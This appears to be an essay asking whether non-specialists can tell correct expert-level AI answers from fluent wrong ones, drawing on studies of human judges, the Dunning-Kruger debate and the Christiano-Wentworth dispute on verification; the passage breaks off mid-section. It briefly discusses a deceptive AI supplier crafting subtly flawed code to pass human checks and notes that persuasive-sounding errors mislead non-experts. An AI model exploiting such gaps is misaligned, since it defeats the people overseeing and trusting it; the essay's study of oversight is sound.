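# Whether Non-Specialists Can Recognize Expert-Level AI Answers, and What Follows for Public Judgments of AI Progress

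## The claim that expert-level progress is invisible to most users

Expert-level questions, such as a research derivation in theoretical physics or a graduate problem in chemistry, ordinarily take years of training in a single subfield to answer. AI models now answer many such questions. Many people form their opinion of AI by using it. If people without the training cannot tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, a model could become much better at hard questions without most of its users noticing.

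Cuprates are copper-oxide ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Their electrons form pairs, and physicists spent years working out whether the pairing is the same in every direction (s-wave) or changes sign between directions (d-wave). In December 2024, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues put this question and 66 others to six AI systems, and specialists graded the responses without knowing which system wrote them (*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, 2025). NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents its user supplies, set out two positions. It based the case for d-wave largely on tunnelling experiments that probe the sign change directly. It based the case for s-wave, or for a mixture of the two, partly on neutron scattering and specific heat measurements in a lanthanum cuprate, and partly on measurements in cuprates doped with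 extra electrons.

The specialists found fault with both of those arguments for s-wave. They noted that neutron scattering does not probe pairing symmetry and that none of the papers in the reference list mentions the technique. Later research had revised the claim about electron-doped cuprates. NotebookLM did favour d-wave in its closing lines, so its overall verdict was right. But a reader from outside the field has little basis for choosing between the two positions, since both are presented in the same even tone, with named materials and measurements. Such a reader could have checked the references and found no mention of neutron scattering, but would still not know whether it can reveal pairing symmetry.

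The specialists also graded NotebookLM highest. Guo and colleagues warned that the systems' authoritative tone lets even subtle errors mislead non-experts. Five of the experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) had the same worry about plausible but incorrect statements. These are specialists' opinions about how other people read, and neither study showed the answers to lay readers.

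A *specialist* here is someone trained in the subfield a question comes from. A *non-specialist* is anyone without that training, so a professor of organic chemistry is a non-specialist about cuprates. A *fluent wrong answer* has the style and structure of expert work but contains an error that invalidates it.

The error can be very small. *Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model* (2026) catalogues a model's mistakes in applying the Bethe ansatz, a method for solving certain models of interacting particles exactly. The model sometimes extended equations from two particles to any number without checking that the method still applied. It also sometimes added a wrong minus sign or put the momenta in the wrong order, which the paper says a human researcher could easily do too. Some derivations had faulty intermediate formulas but a correct final one, and for a reader who needs only the final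 formula, those are not wrong answers in the sense above. In First Proof, an experiment in which people used AI to attack research mathematics problems whose solutions the organisers had encrypted, most submissions appeared to be "very convincing nonsense", according to Scientific American. The magazine expected that specialists would need days to check them.

### Lovely's essay and its evidence

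The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) claimed that expert-level progress is invisible to most users in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, published in TIME on 8 January 2025. Many observers at the time thought AI progress was slowing. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains, and press reports described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. On 19 December Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, wrote of the "lack of a convincing leap forward" since GPT-4. The next day OpenAI announced o3, a "reasoning" model that uses extra computation to work through a problem before it answers.

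Lovely argued that progress had not stalled and had "just become invisible to most people". Most of the evidence came from technical tests. On a set of graduate-level science questions, AI scored barely above chance in June 2023 and higher than specialists in September 2024. On SWE-Bench, which measures whether AI can fix real bugs in open-source software, the top score on the verified version rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gave human experts and AI agents the same novel machine-learning tasks. The agents did better when both had two hours, but the median expert overtook them when given longer. At eight hours, the best agents still beat well over a third of the experts.

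All of this is evidence that models had improved, but the essay offers much less evidence that users failed to see the improvement. Lovely pointed to headlines in the *Wall Street Journal*, *WIRED* and the *New York Times* that suggested a slowdown, and to the many news sites that didn't mention o3. Otherwise the essay relies on the plausible remark that most people won't notice better answers to graduate science questions "because they aren't doing graduate-level science work".

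The essay originally cited a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, as a sign that AI was already speeding up science. MIT later said that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse, and TIME removed the reference but kept the sentence about "some evidence" of acceleration. The tests on science questions, software and machine learning don't depend on the paper.

Lovely worried about the effect on policy. Everyday users still ran into invented facts and elementary mistakes, which made it easy to dismiss advances in specialised fields. Policymakers and the public might therefore stop paying attention. Many people in AI already believed that the US government would not require safeguards without a "warning shot", such as an alarming demonstration or a disaster. Lovely feared that dangerous systems might arrive without such a warning, or with one that nobody heeded.

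Lovely, a journalist who covered AI closely, once shared casual users' impression that progress had stalled. In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), Lovely recalled predicting in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint, having seen only "marginal improvements" since GPT-4. The post attributes the change of mind to new reasoning models and their results on technical tests, and does not describe noticing better answers in ordinary use. Piper (2025), in *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, similarly concluded that progress had become less visible to casual observers.

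Newer models have since replaced the ones in that debate. By late 2026 the graduate science test was "clearly saturated" (Epoch AI, *RIP classic benchmarks*), meaning that the leading models had little left to gain on it. In November, Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a mathematician working with the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

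### The argument in steps

Put as a chain of reasoning, the claim looks like this:

1. Newer models improve mainly on questions above most users' competence.
2. Users cannot tell right answers to such questions from wrong ones.
3. So users see no improvement when they use the newer models.
4. So users' impression that progress has stalled is weak evidence that it has.

Lovely did not set out the argument this way, and barely mentions in the essay the premise that users can't tell right answers from wrong ones. But the argument depends on that premise, because without it a curious user could put some hard questions to an old model and a new one and see the difference.

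A little algebra shows how much depends on that premise. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are correct. Let $h$, the *true acceptance rate*, be the share of correct answers that a judge accepts as correct, and let $f$, the *false acceptance rate*, be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The share of all answers that the judge accepts is then

$$A = ph + (1-p)f = f + p(h-f).$$

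The difference $h - f$ is the judge's *discrimination*. When a better model raises the share of correct answers from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the share that the judge accepts rises by $(p_2 - p_1)(h - f)$. If discrimination is zero, the accepted share does not rise, however good the new model is. Suppose a user accepts 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, and a new model raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 90%. The user then accepts 89% of answers, up from 84%. Out of ten answers from either model, the user will typically accept eight or nine.

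The calculation holds $h$ and $f$ fixed across models, which may not be realistic. If a new model only presents its errors more convincingly, $f$ rises, so non-specialists can see progress that hasn't happened as well as miss progress that has. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) compares models on questions in quantum field theory, the framework behind particle physics. The share of wrong answers fell from 14.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.3% with the later Claude Opus 5.5, and the kind of error changed too. When weaker models made errors, they mostly applied the wrong physics. Stronger models usually had the physics right but miscalculated, substituted a familiar textbook result for the one the question called for, or worked out a different quantity. Those errors are presumably harder for a non-specialist to catch, since the surrounding physics is sound.

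There is some direct evidence that improvement is concentrated on hard questions. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a test in which human raters compared unlabelled answers from the older GPT-4o and from o1-preview, an early version of o3's predecessor, o1. The raters preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. Someone who used the new model to polish emails might have had no improvement to notice. The result is also slight evidence against the premise that most users can't tell right answers from wrong ones, because the raters noticed the gain in technical fields. However, OpenAI did not say how much mathematics or programming they knew.

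The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy restated the contrast in 2026, as The Decoder reported in *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. He described two groups talking past each other. One had tried a free version of ChatGPT and remembered its silly mistakes, and the other used the newest paid models for professional programming, mathematics and research. Part of this difference comes from which models people have used, not from their competence to judge the answers. Karpathy also said that the gains fall where developers can train models most efficiently, on tasks whose results a computer can check automatically, including much of coding and mathematics. This complicates the claim that non-specialists can't see the gains, because they can sometimes use the same check, for instance by running the program.

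Users' sense that progress is slow may also be partly accurate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts of the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google did. Naam still calls the real capabilities impressive but disputes how large the progress is. This gap is a reason not to treat every rise in a test score as progress that the public has missed.

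Even if every step holds, the conclusion is modest. People's impression that progress has stalled is evidence of a stall only to the extent that they would be more likely to have it during a stall than during rapid progress. If they would be equally likely to have it in both cases, it isn't evidence either way, and determining whether models are improving requires other evidence.

### Producing, checking, ranking and asking

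People who say that users "can't see" AI progress may have any of four things in mind, and they often run them together.

Users' inability to produce an answer does little by itself to hide progress from them, because they may still be able to check the answer. Few people could factor 8,633 in their heads, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 times 97 is 8,633.

Being unable to *check* an answer is more serious. The lay reader with the sentence about neutron scattering was in this position. Such a reader can guess, or can rely on *deference*, accepting an answer because of its source. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for reliable ways for people or weaker systems to check AI systems that know more than they do. In mathematics, software called a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, can do much of this checking by verifying every logical step of a proof written in a formal language.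 Someone still has to make sure that the *formal statement*, the theorem as written in that language, matches what mathematicians mean by it.

A user may also be unable to *rank* two models. The usual way to ask for a ranking is a *preference vote*, in which a user sees two AI answers side by side and picks one, with no answer key. Even a user who checks answers perfectly can't rank two models that both get everything right, and this happens as soon as the user runs out of hard questions. In Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a journalist who tried o1 at its release found it "surprisingly difficult to craft puzzles that o1 couldn't solve". People who check answers badly may still rank models well as a crowd. The gap between 84% and 89% in the example above would be hard to detect in ten answers, but with a thousand answers from each model it would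 be clearly distinguishable from chance.

Finally, a user may never *ask* a hard question. Lovely's remark about graduate-level science work and most of the essay are about this. This still fairly described many people in September 2026, when Lambert (2026) wrote in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that AI products remained fringe, only slightly useful or simply confusing in average people's lives.

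Specialists who ask hard questions can notice a change quickly. According to The Stack, the mathematician Terence Tao tested o1 in September 2024 and compared the experience to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", whereas earlier models had been closer to an incompetent one. By March 2026, he was calling current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao*. Tao both asks hard questions and can check the answers, so his example can't show which matters more.

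If most users miss expert-level progress only because they never ask hard questions, a good demonstration would correct their impression of AI. If they can't check the answers, the demonstration would give them a confidently written page of physics that they must take on trust, which an older model could also have produced. An experiment can separate the two explanations by giving non-specialists hard questions with answers, some right and some wrong, and measuring their discrimination, or how well they tell the right answers from the wrong ones. If never asking was the whole obstacle, discrimination should be well above zero.

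## Theory: when judging an answer takes as much knowledge as producing it

If users' discrimination is above zero, they will eventually notice a better model. How many answers they have to judge first depends on the gap between $h$ and $f$, and can be estimated using the formula for the accepted share, $A = f + p(h-f)$. In a hypothetical example, a non-specialist accepts 85% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, while a specialist accepts 95% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones. A new model then raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 90%.

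| Judge | $h$ | $f$ | Accepts from old model | Accepts from new model | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specialist | 0.85 | 0.80 | 82% | 84.5% | about 3,600 |
| Specialist | 0.95 | 0.15 | 47% | 87% | about 22 |

The last column comes from a standard approximation for comparing two percentages:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar{A}(1-\bar{A})}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the average of the judge's two acceptance rates and $\delta$ is the difference between them. A judge who has seen $n$ answers from each model has about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. For the non-specialist, $\bar{A}$ is 0.8325 and $\delta$ is 0.025, so $n$ is roughly 3,600. For the specialist, they are 0.67 and 0.40, so $n$ is 22.

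A specialist could check 22 hard answers, though it might take days. A non-specialist could in principle detect the improvement by reading thousands of graduate chemistry answers, but nobody reads that many to form an opinion of a chatbot. Because $\delta$ is proportional to $h-f$, the number of answers needed rises steeply as discrimination ($h-f$) shrinks. If the non-specialist accepted 84% of wrong answers instead of 80%, they would need about 83,000 answers.

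Pooled judgments can reveal an improvement that individual judges would often miss. If 360 such non-specialists each judged ten answers from each model, their combined verdicts would probably show the improvement, though any one of them could easily have accepted more answers from the old model. Pooling also cancels only the mistakes that differ from person to person. If the same confident phrasing fools nearly everyone, adding judges only gives a more precise measure of the phrasing's effect.

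The non-specialist's approval of a single answer is very weak evidence that the answer is correct. Overall, 40% of the old model's answers are correct. Among the ones the non-specialist accepts, the share is 41%, and among the ones the specialist accepts, it is 81%.

When a non-specialist accepts correct and incorrect answers at nearly the same rate, small changes in $h$ or $f$ from one model to the next, such as those caused by a change in style, can affect approval more than a large change in accuracy. If a new model is no more accurate than the old one but the non-specialist accepts 85% of its errors, approval rises from 82% to 85%, slightly more than it did when accuracy went from 40% to 90%. If instead the 90%-accurate model's correct answers are harder to follow and the non-specialist accepts only 82% of them, approval ends up just under 82%, and the large improvement in accuracy doesn't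 show.

### Whether judging takes the same skill as doing

One reason to expect low discrimination from non-specialists is that the skills that make someone competent in a field are often "the very same skills necessary to evaluate competence in that domain", as Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*. In their example, someone who doesn't know the grammatical rule for a construction will get it wrong when writing and, for the same reason, miss the mistake when reading. They meant this to cover judgments of other people's work as well as one's own.

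The paper is famous for its findings on self-assessment. Cornell undergraduates took tests of humour, logic or grammar and then estimated how well they had done. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. This pattern became known as the Dunning–Kruger effect.

Kruger and Dunning also tested how well students could judge other people's work. A few weeks after the grammar test, they invited back the 17 students who had scored in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter. Each student received five tests that classmates had completed and estimated how many of the 20 questions each classmate had got right. The top students' estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average and were off by about 1.8 questions per test. The bottom students' estimates correlated at 0.37 on average and were off by about 3.5 questions per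 test.

The weak students were worse judges, but the grades they gave still tracked the true scores to some extent. After seeing the five tests, the strong students realised they had done better relative to their classmates than they thought, and raised their estimates of their own rank. The weak students did not learn from the comparison. They had seen better work than their own but did not lower their estimates. A user who reads an excellent AI answer without recognising its quality would be in a similar position. However, this was a small experiment with a multiple-choice test, and nobody had written the answers to sound convincing.

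Critics soon questioned the self-assessment result. A test score is partly luck, and the people at the bottom of a ranking have on average had more bad luck than good. Their estimates of themselves will therefore look too high next to their scores, even if everyone is equally poor at self-assessment. This is *regression to the mean*. Most people also rate themselves above average, which makes the errors at the bottom larger than those at the top. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, repeated the study and found that these two tendencies accounted for the pattern. (Krueger is not the Kruger of the original paper.)

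The argument was still going twenty years later. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) cites research designed to avoid the statistical problem. One team sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses, not by the exam on which they were estimating their performance, and found a smaller effect. The paper also cites a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation. Of the 36 who failed the assessment, only three realised at first that they had failed, and only 17 did after watching a video of themselves.

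The most careful test of the Dunning-Kruger effect came from one of its critics. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, gave 151 students and graduates 90 visual puzzles, each with two possible answers, and asked after each one how confident they were. They measured skill on a separate set of puzzles. The usual pattern appeared again, but differences in the scores themselves, rather than in self-insight, explained it. Weak solvers weren't overconfident, and they were less confident than strong ones.

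Yet the two camps agree that weak solvers are also worse at telling which of their answers are right. As far as McIntosh and colleagues could measure, weak solvers used the information they had as well as anyone else did, but they had less of it. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths ran two studies, one on grammar and one on logical reasoning, with about 4,000 participants each. A model in which low scorers are less able to tell whether an answer is correct fitted the results better than one in which everybody is equally able.

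The model by Jansen and colleagues has the same form as the formula for the accepted share. Each person has a probability $\epsilon$ of being mistaken about whether an answer is right. The person therefore accepts a share $1-\epsilon$ of correct answers and a share $\epsilon$ of wrong ones, and discrimination, the difference between these shares, is $1-2\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the person is guessing and discrimination is zero.

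The dispute over overconfidence therefore matters little for judgments of AI. Non-specialists can be well aware of the limits of their knowledge and still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. That awareness may lead them to accept fewer answers, but this lowers both $h$ and $f$.

Most of this research probably makes judging look harder than it is, because the participants were mainly judging their own answers. People who know that an answer is wrong usually give a different one, so the errors that remain are the ones they find hard to see. Somebody else's answer can contain an argument, a reference or a repeatable calculation that the reader didn't know, so people sometimes recognise a good solution that they would never have found.

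Non-specialists can also confidently reject a correct answer. Dunning describes a study that asked people how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded annually. The answer is £265, but some people confidently say £200 because they assume the money grows by the same £5 every year. Shown both answers, they would presumably accept £200 and reject £265. On questions like this, people accept correct answers less often than wrong ones ($h < f$), so discrimination is negative and a more accurate model gets less approval. Lay theories of this kind are common in physics and medicine, so zero discrimination isn't necessarily the worst case.

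### When the outcome never settles the matter

Buyers can often judge a product without understanding how it works. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a repaired car starts. Economists call something an *experience good* if buyers learn its quality by using it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the category of *credence goods*, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them, at least not without great expense. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers in the same way whether or not the appendix was diseased, and has only the surgeon's word that the operation was necessary.

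Expert answers from AI can be experience goods or credence goods, depending on what the user does with them. A programmer who asks for a function and runs it will often find out within minutes whether it works. Someone who asks out of curiosity whether the pairing in cuprates is s-wave or d-wave won't use the answer for anything that would show whether it is right. Most casual expert-level questions are probably like this. Wrong answers to them have no consequences for the user, so experience can't correct the user's impression of the model.

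Even when an answer's consequences would show whether it is good, people may have to choose before seeing them. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a historical example in *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020). Dairy farmers knew that cowpox protected against smallpox, and in 1774 one of them, Benjamin Jesty of Dorset, successfully inoculated his wife and two children by scratching pus from an infected cow into their arms. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in May of that year. The king could have offered any sum for a remedy, but he couldn't have told Jesty from the many sellers of useless cures, and the leading doctors would probably have warned him against Jesty.

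The vaccine was a credence good only at first. The Jesty family stayed healthy through later waves of smallpox, and anyone who tracked enough such families could have seen the effect. But that took years and many cases, and the king had only days. *What Money Cannot Buy* also concedes that it is often easier to tell which of several supposed experts is right than to work everything out alone.

### Answers that come with a check

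People can check some answers quickly themselves, without trusting the source. For example, the simplest way to find the factors of 8,633 is to divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first to divide it exactly is 89, the 24th prime. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes a single multiplication.

The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. For a four-digit number this method needs at most 25 trial divisions, since any number below 10,000 that isn't prime has a prime factor below 100. For an eight-digit number it can need 1,229, while multiplying the factors back together still takes only a few minutes with pencil and paper. Computers have much better ways to search, but finding factors can be impractical for them too. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes, where a computer can check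 the factors in a split second but finding them is practically impossible.

Computer scientists use the name *NP* for the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Every "yes" must have a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. For example, 89 is a certificate for the question "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" The class *P* contains the questions that a computer can answer from scratch within the same kind of limit. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are, then for some questions finding the answer is fundamentally harder than checking it.

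Certificates are the best reason to doubt that expert-level progress has to be invisible. If a model produces a certificate for a problem it used to fail at, anyone who can check the certificate can see the improvement, with $h$ near one and $f$ near zero. AI models have produced some such certificates for research problems.

But NP is a poor guide to what a non-specialist can check, for two reasons. First, its definition limits the number of steps in a check but assumes the checker knows which steps to perform. Everyone learns multiplication at school, but checking a step in a physics derivation, which may take only a minute, requires knowing when the method applies. Second, the definition requires short proofs only for "yes" answers. A single working attack proves that a program has a security hole, but there is often no comparably short proof that it has none.

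Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* compares how hard everyday tasks are to do with how hard they are to check. A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check. Teams of engineers took years to write the code behind Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims take much longer to check than to make. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

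Preparation can make a task easier to check. Wei notes that checking the final answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial with an answer key, as is checking many programs with a good set of tests. Like Karpathy, Wei expects AI to improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check in this way. But a user who later asks a new question of the same kind lacks the answer key that the developer had during training. Progress can therefore be fast because the answers were checkable and still be hard for the user to see.

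### The dispute over whether checking is easier than producing

People who work on AI safety have argued for years about how far the factoring example generalises. They care because one plan for making advanced AI safe is to have AI systems do much of the research and have people check it. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that in almost all areas, "verification is easier than generation". Wentworth has long disputed this, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) he traces most of their other disagreements about AI to this one.

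Christiano's evidence is mostly practical. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and seeing that quantum mechanics explains the known phenomena is far easier than inventing the theory. A buyer can test a claim that a chip is fast by running programs on it. A software user can try the program, read an explanation of how it works and ask for tests.

Wentworth's best-known counterexample uses the *halting problem* from computer science, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can solve this problem in every case, yet writing a program that stops is trivial. For some tasks, then, producing a good example is easy but recognising one can be impossible.

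Christiano replied that the example concerns borderline cases, which a customer doesn't have to accept. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, the builder can make it twelve inches tall and nobody will need a precise ruler. Likewise, a customer who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Wentworth answered that this won't work against a deceptive supplier, who will look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't. Christiano asked for an example of a software flaw that people would struggle to recognise even after someone had pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common. Christiano answered that one can go looking for them. He had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could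 recognise those tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

Returning whatever isn't obviously right is sensible for a customer, but much less useful for somebody who wants to know whether AI is improving. A non-specialist who rejects every research answer they can't follow will accept few wrong answers, but will also reject nearly all the correct ones, so both $h$ and $f$ fall towards zero and the gap between them stays small. Someone following this policy will see progress only where new models start to give answers in a form they can check. Christiano's argument requires that people can get *some* trustworthy work from AI, which may be possible even if they can't judge most of what it can do.

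The slogan itself has a similar problem. It compares how hard checking and producing are for the same person, so it can be true even when checking is too hard for a non-specialist. A proof that takes a mathematician a year to find and a month to check fits the slogan, but an outsider still can't check it. Several of Christiano's examples assume a judge from inside the field. For instance, he says that even a mediocre researcher in theoretical computer science can recognise an important new idea. That may well be true, but such a researcher is a specialist by the definitions used here.

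Even specialists sometimes fail to spot an error. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a flaw, which others could then confirm. This supports Christiano's claim that a specific, correct criticism is much easier to check than a whole argument. But somebody has to find the criticism first, and a non-specialist reading alone has nobody to do it.

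Wentworth's own everyday examples have a different weakness, because two of those in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* don't show that non-specialists are worse judges than specialists. One is choosing the best refrigerator. A reader replied to the post that this isn't a "problem" in the sense that complexity theory uses, since nobody can state precisely what would count as the right choice. The other is deciding whether a biology paper's main result is correct. A single paper often doesn't contain enough information to show this, so a biologist couldn't be sure either without more experiments. A better example is making sure that a contractor's code does what the customer wants and has no security holes, since a security expert would know where to look and most customers wouldn't.

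Whether a non-specialist can recognize an expert-level AI answer therefore depends heavily on the form of the answer. Christiano's examples fit answers that do something a user can observe, such as a program with a known purpose, a chip design that someone has built, or a number that can be put back into an equation. A non-specialist may be able to notice a better model after a few tries with such answers. Wentworth's examples fit answers that must get many separate things right, when the user doesn't know what those things are. The review of cuprate experiments is one of these, since a reader who has never heard of neutron scattering has no reason to question its use there.

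Non-specialists can partly check many research answers, such as the Bethe ansatz derivations. Someone who can program but doesn't know the method could catch an extra minus sign by comparing the final formula with a brute-force calculation for two or three particles. But the test would provide little evidence about larger numbers of particles, where the model sometimes extended its equations without justification. The user would also have to think of the test and know that agreement for two particles isn't enough.

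## Experiments on non-specialists judging answers unaided

The graduate science test behind Lovely's figures is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. While building it, Rein and colleagues (*GPQA*, 2023) tried the questions on two groups. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the question's field scored 65%. Similarly educated people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would earn 25%.

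Someone who knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest scores $k + (1-k)/4$ on average. A score of 34% therefore corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and 65% to knowing 53%. By this estimate, a physicist who searched for half an hour found the answer to about one biology question in eight.

GPQA is only indirect evidence of how well non-specialists judge AI answers, because its participants answered the questions themselves and weren't given written answers to judge. The reasoning in a written answer might have helped or misled them. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in 2023, but leading models now score above 90% on its most selective subset, so a non-specialist who asks one of them a GPQA question will usually get a right answer. It is still unclear whether non-specialists can recognize the wrong answers.

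*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge whether an AI's answers are correct. Participants in the United States, recruited online, each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Two groups saw exam questions, from high-school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. A third group saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. The models answered between 50% and 63% of the questions correctly.

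The AUC is how often a participant gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% for someone who is guessing and 100% for a perfect judge. The three groups averaged 59%, 60% and 59%. For a judge who only accepts or rejects each answer, the AUC equals $(1 + h - f)/2$, so 59% corresponds to a discrimination of 0.18.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 75% to 78%. Participants saw only the models' text, which conveyed less about whether an answer was right. On the exam questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

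The trivia group did no better than the others, though its questions needed no specialist training. Explanations apparently help little when the reader doesn't know the fact, whether the subject is law or television.

### Judging a model and deferring to it

An earlier experiment at Anthropic seemed much more encouraging. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, hired people to answer 100 questions from the same collection of exam questions. People working alone scored 57%, and those who could chat with an Anthropic chatbot of the time scored 75%. The chatbot by itself scored 57% when asked plainly and 66% with the best prompting method. Another group answered questions about short stories that they had too little time to read in full. They scored 49% alone and 77% with the chatbot, whose best score by itself was 67%.

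The participants were cautious about trusting the model. They asked it for definitions before asking for an answer, and they cleared its memory and asked again to check for contradictions. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. Still, the results come from only four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question. Real users of AI don't get this feedback, although accuracy barely improved between the first and second halves of the work.

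People could score 75% on the exam questions without judging the model's answers at all. By the same correction for guessing, people who score 57% know about 43% of the answers. Suppose they answer those questions themselves and copy the model on the rest. If the model is right on 57% of the rest, copying adds 33 percentage points, for a total of 76%. That total is probably a little too high, since the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. The calculation doesn't prove that anyone worked this way, but the result is about what one would expect from people who can't tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones on unfamiliar questions.

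In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that participants answering exam questions sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. The same pattern appeared in a replication, but not in the task with the stories. If cross-examining the model made people accurate, longer conversations should have produced right answers more often. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they knew and deferred when they didn't. However, people probably also talk longer about harder questions, so the message counts can't show whether this explanation is right.

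Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with questions that few participants could answer alone, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The 192 participants, recruited online, each got four two-option questions and could question a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. They knew that the model was right most of the time. Its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

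Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but anyone who had accepted all the model's initial answers would have scored 75%. Half the participants had also read AI-written arguments for both options, and the other half reached 69%.

The participants' answers show that they had some ability to judge the model. When the model's initial answer was right, the odds they gave it rose about 4.5-fold on average after the conversation, compared with about 2.2-fold when it was wrong. In 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong, the participant got the question right. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that participants ended up agreeing with about 82% of the model's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, a discrimination of about 0.20. Some of this was not due to the participants' own judgment, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model itself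 had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

How can people with some discrimination do worse than people who accept everything? The reason is that they also reject some right answers. If a share $p$ of the model's answers are right, judging beats accepting everything only when

$$\frac{1-f}{1-h} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When a model is right 75% of the time, a judge's rejections are mostly correct only if the judge rejects wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. These participants rejected about 38% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones, only about twice the rate. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to be above 19. So as models improve, it makes more sense for non-specialists to defer to them, and a non-specialist's agreement becomes weaker evidence about any particular answer.

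A second study by Recchia and colleagues addressed the objections that people online spend little effort on such tasks and that in real life they could look things up. They paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to work through 48 questions from the same fields over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using AI. The model was again right 75% of the time.

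Freelancers who had only GPT-4's answer and the web scored 74% after hours of research, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer. Those who also received research suggestions written by GPT-4 scored 73%. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence in wrong answers grew less. Recchia and colleagues think that people took support for any part of an answer as support for its conclusion. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, introduced partway through, did not prevent this.

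Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 58% and 50%. Ten people are too few to show that reading GPT-4's answers lowered the scores of the 106. But a capable non-specialist with a search engine could evidently find most of the answers, so a lack of information on the web doesn't explain why so few of the 106 caught GPT-4's mistakes.

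### What makes a wrong answer persuasive

Readers who can't follow an answer may judge it by its length and tone. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 179 people. They had the models write long explanations, short explanations and answers with no explanation, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." They also varied how confident the wording was, regardless of whether the answer was right.

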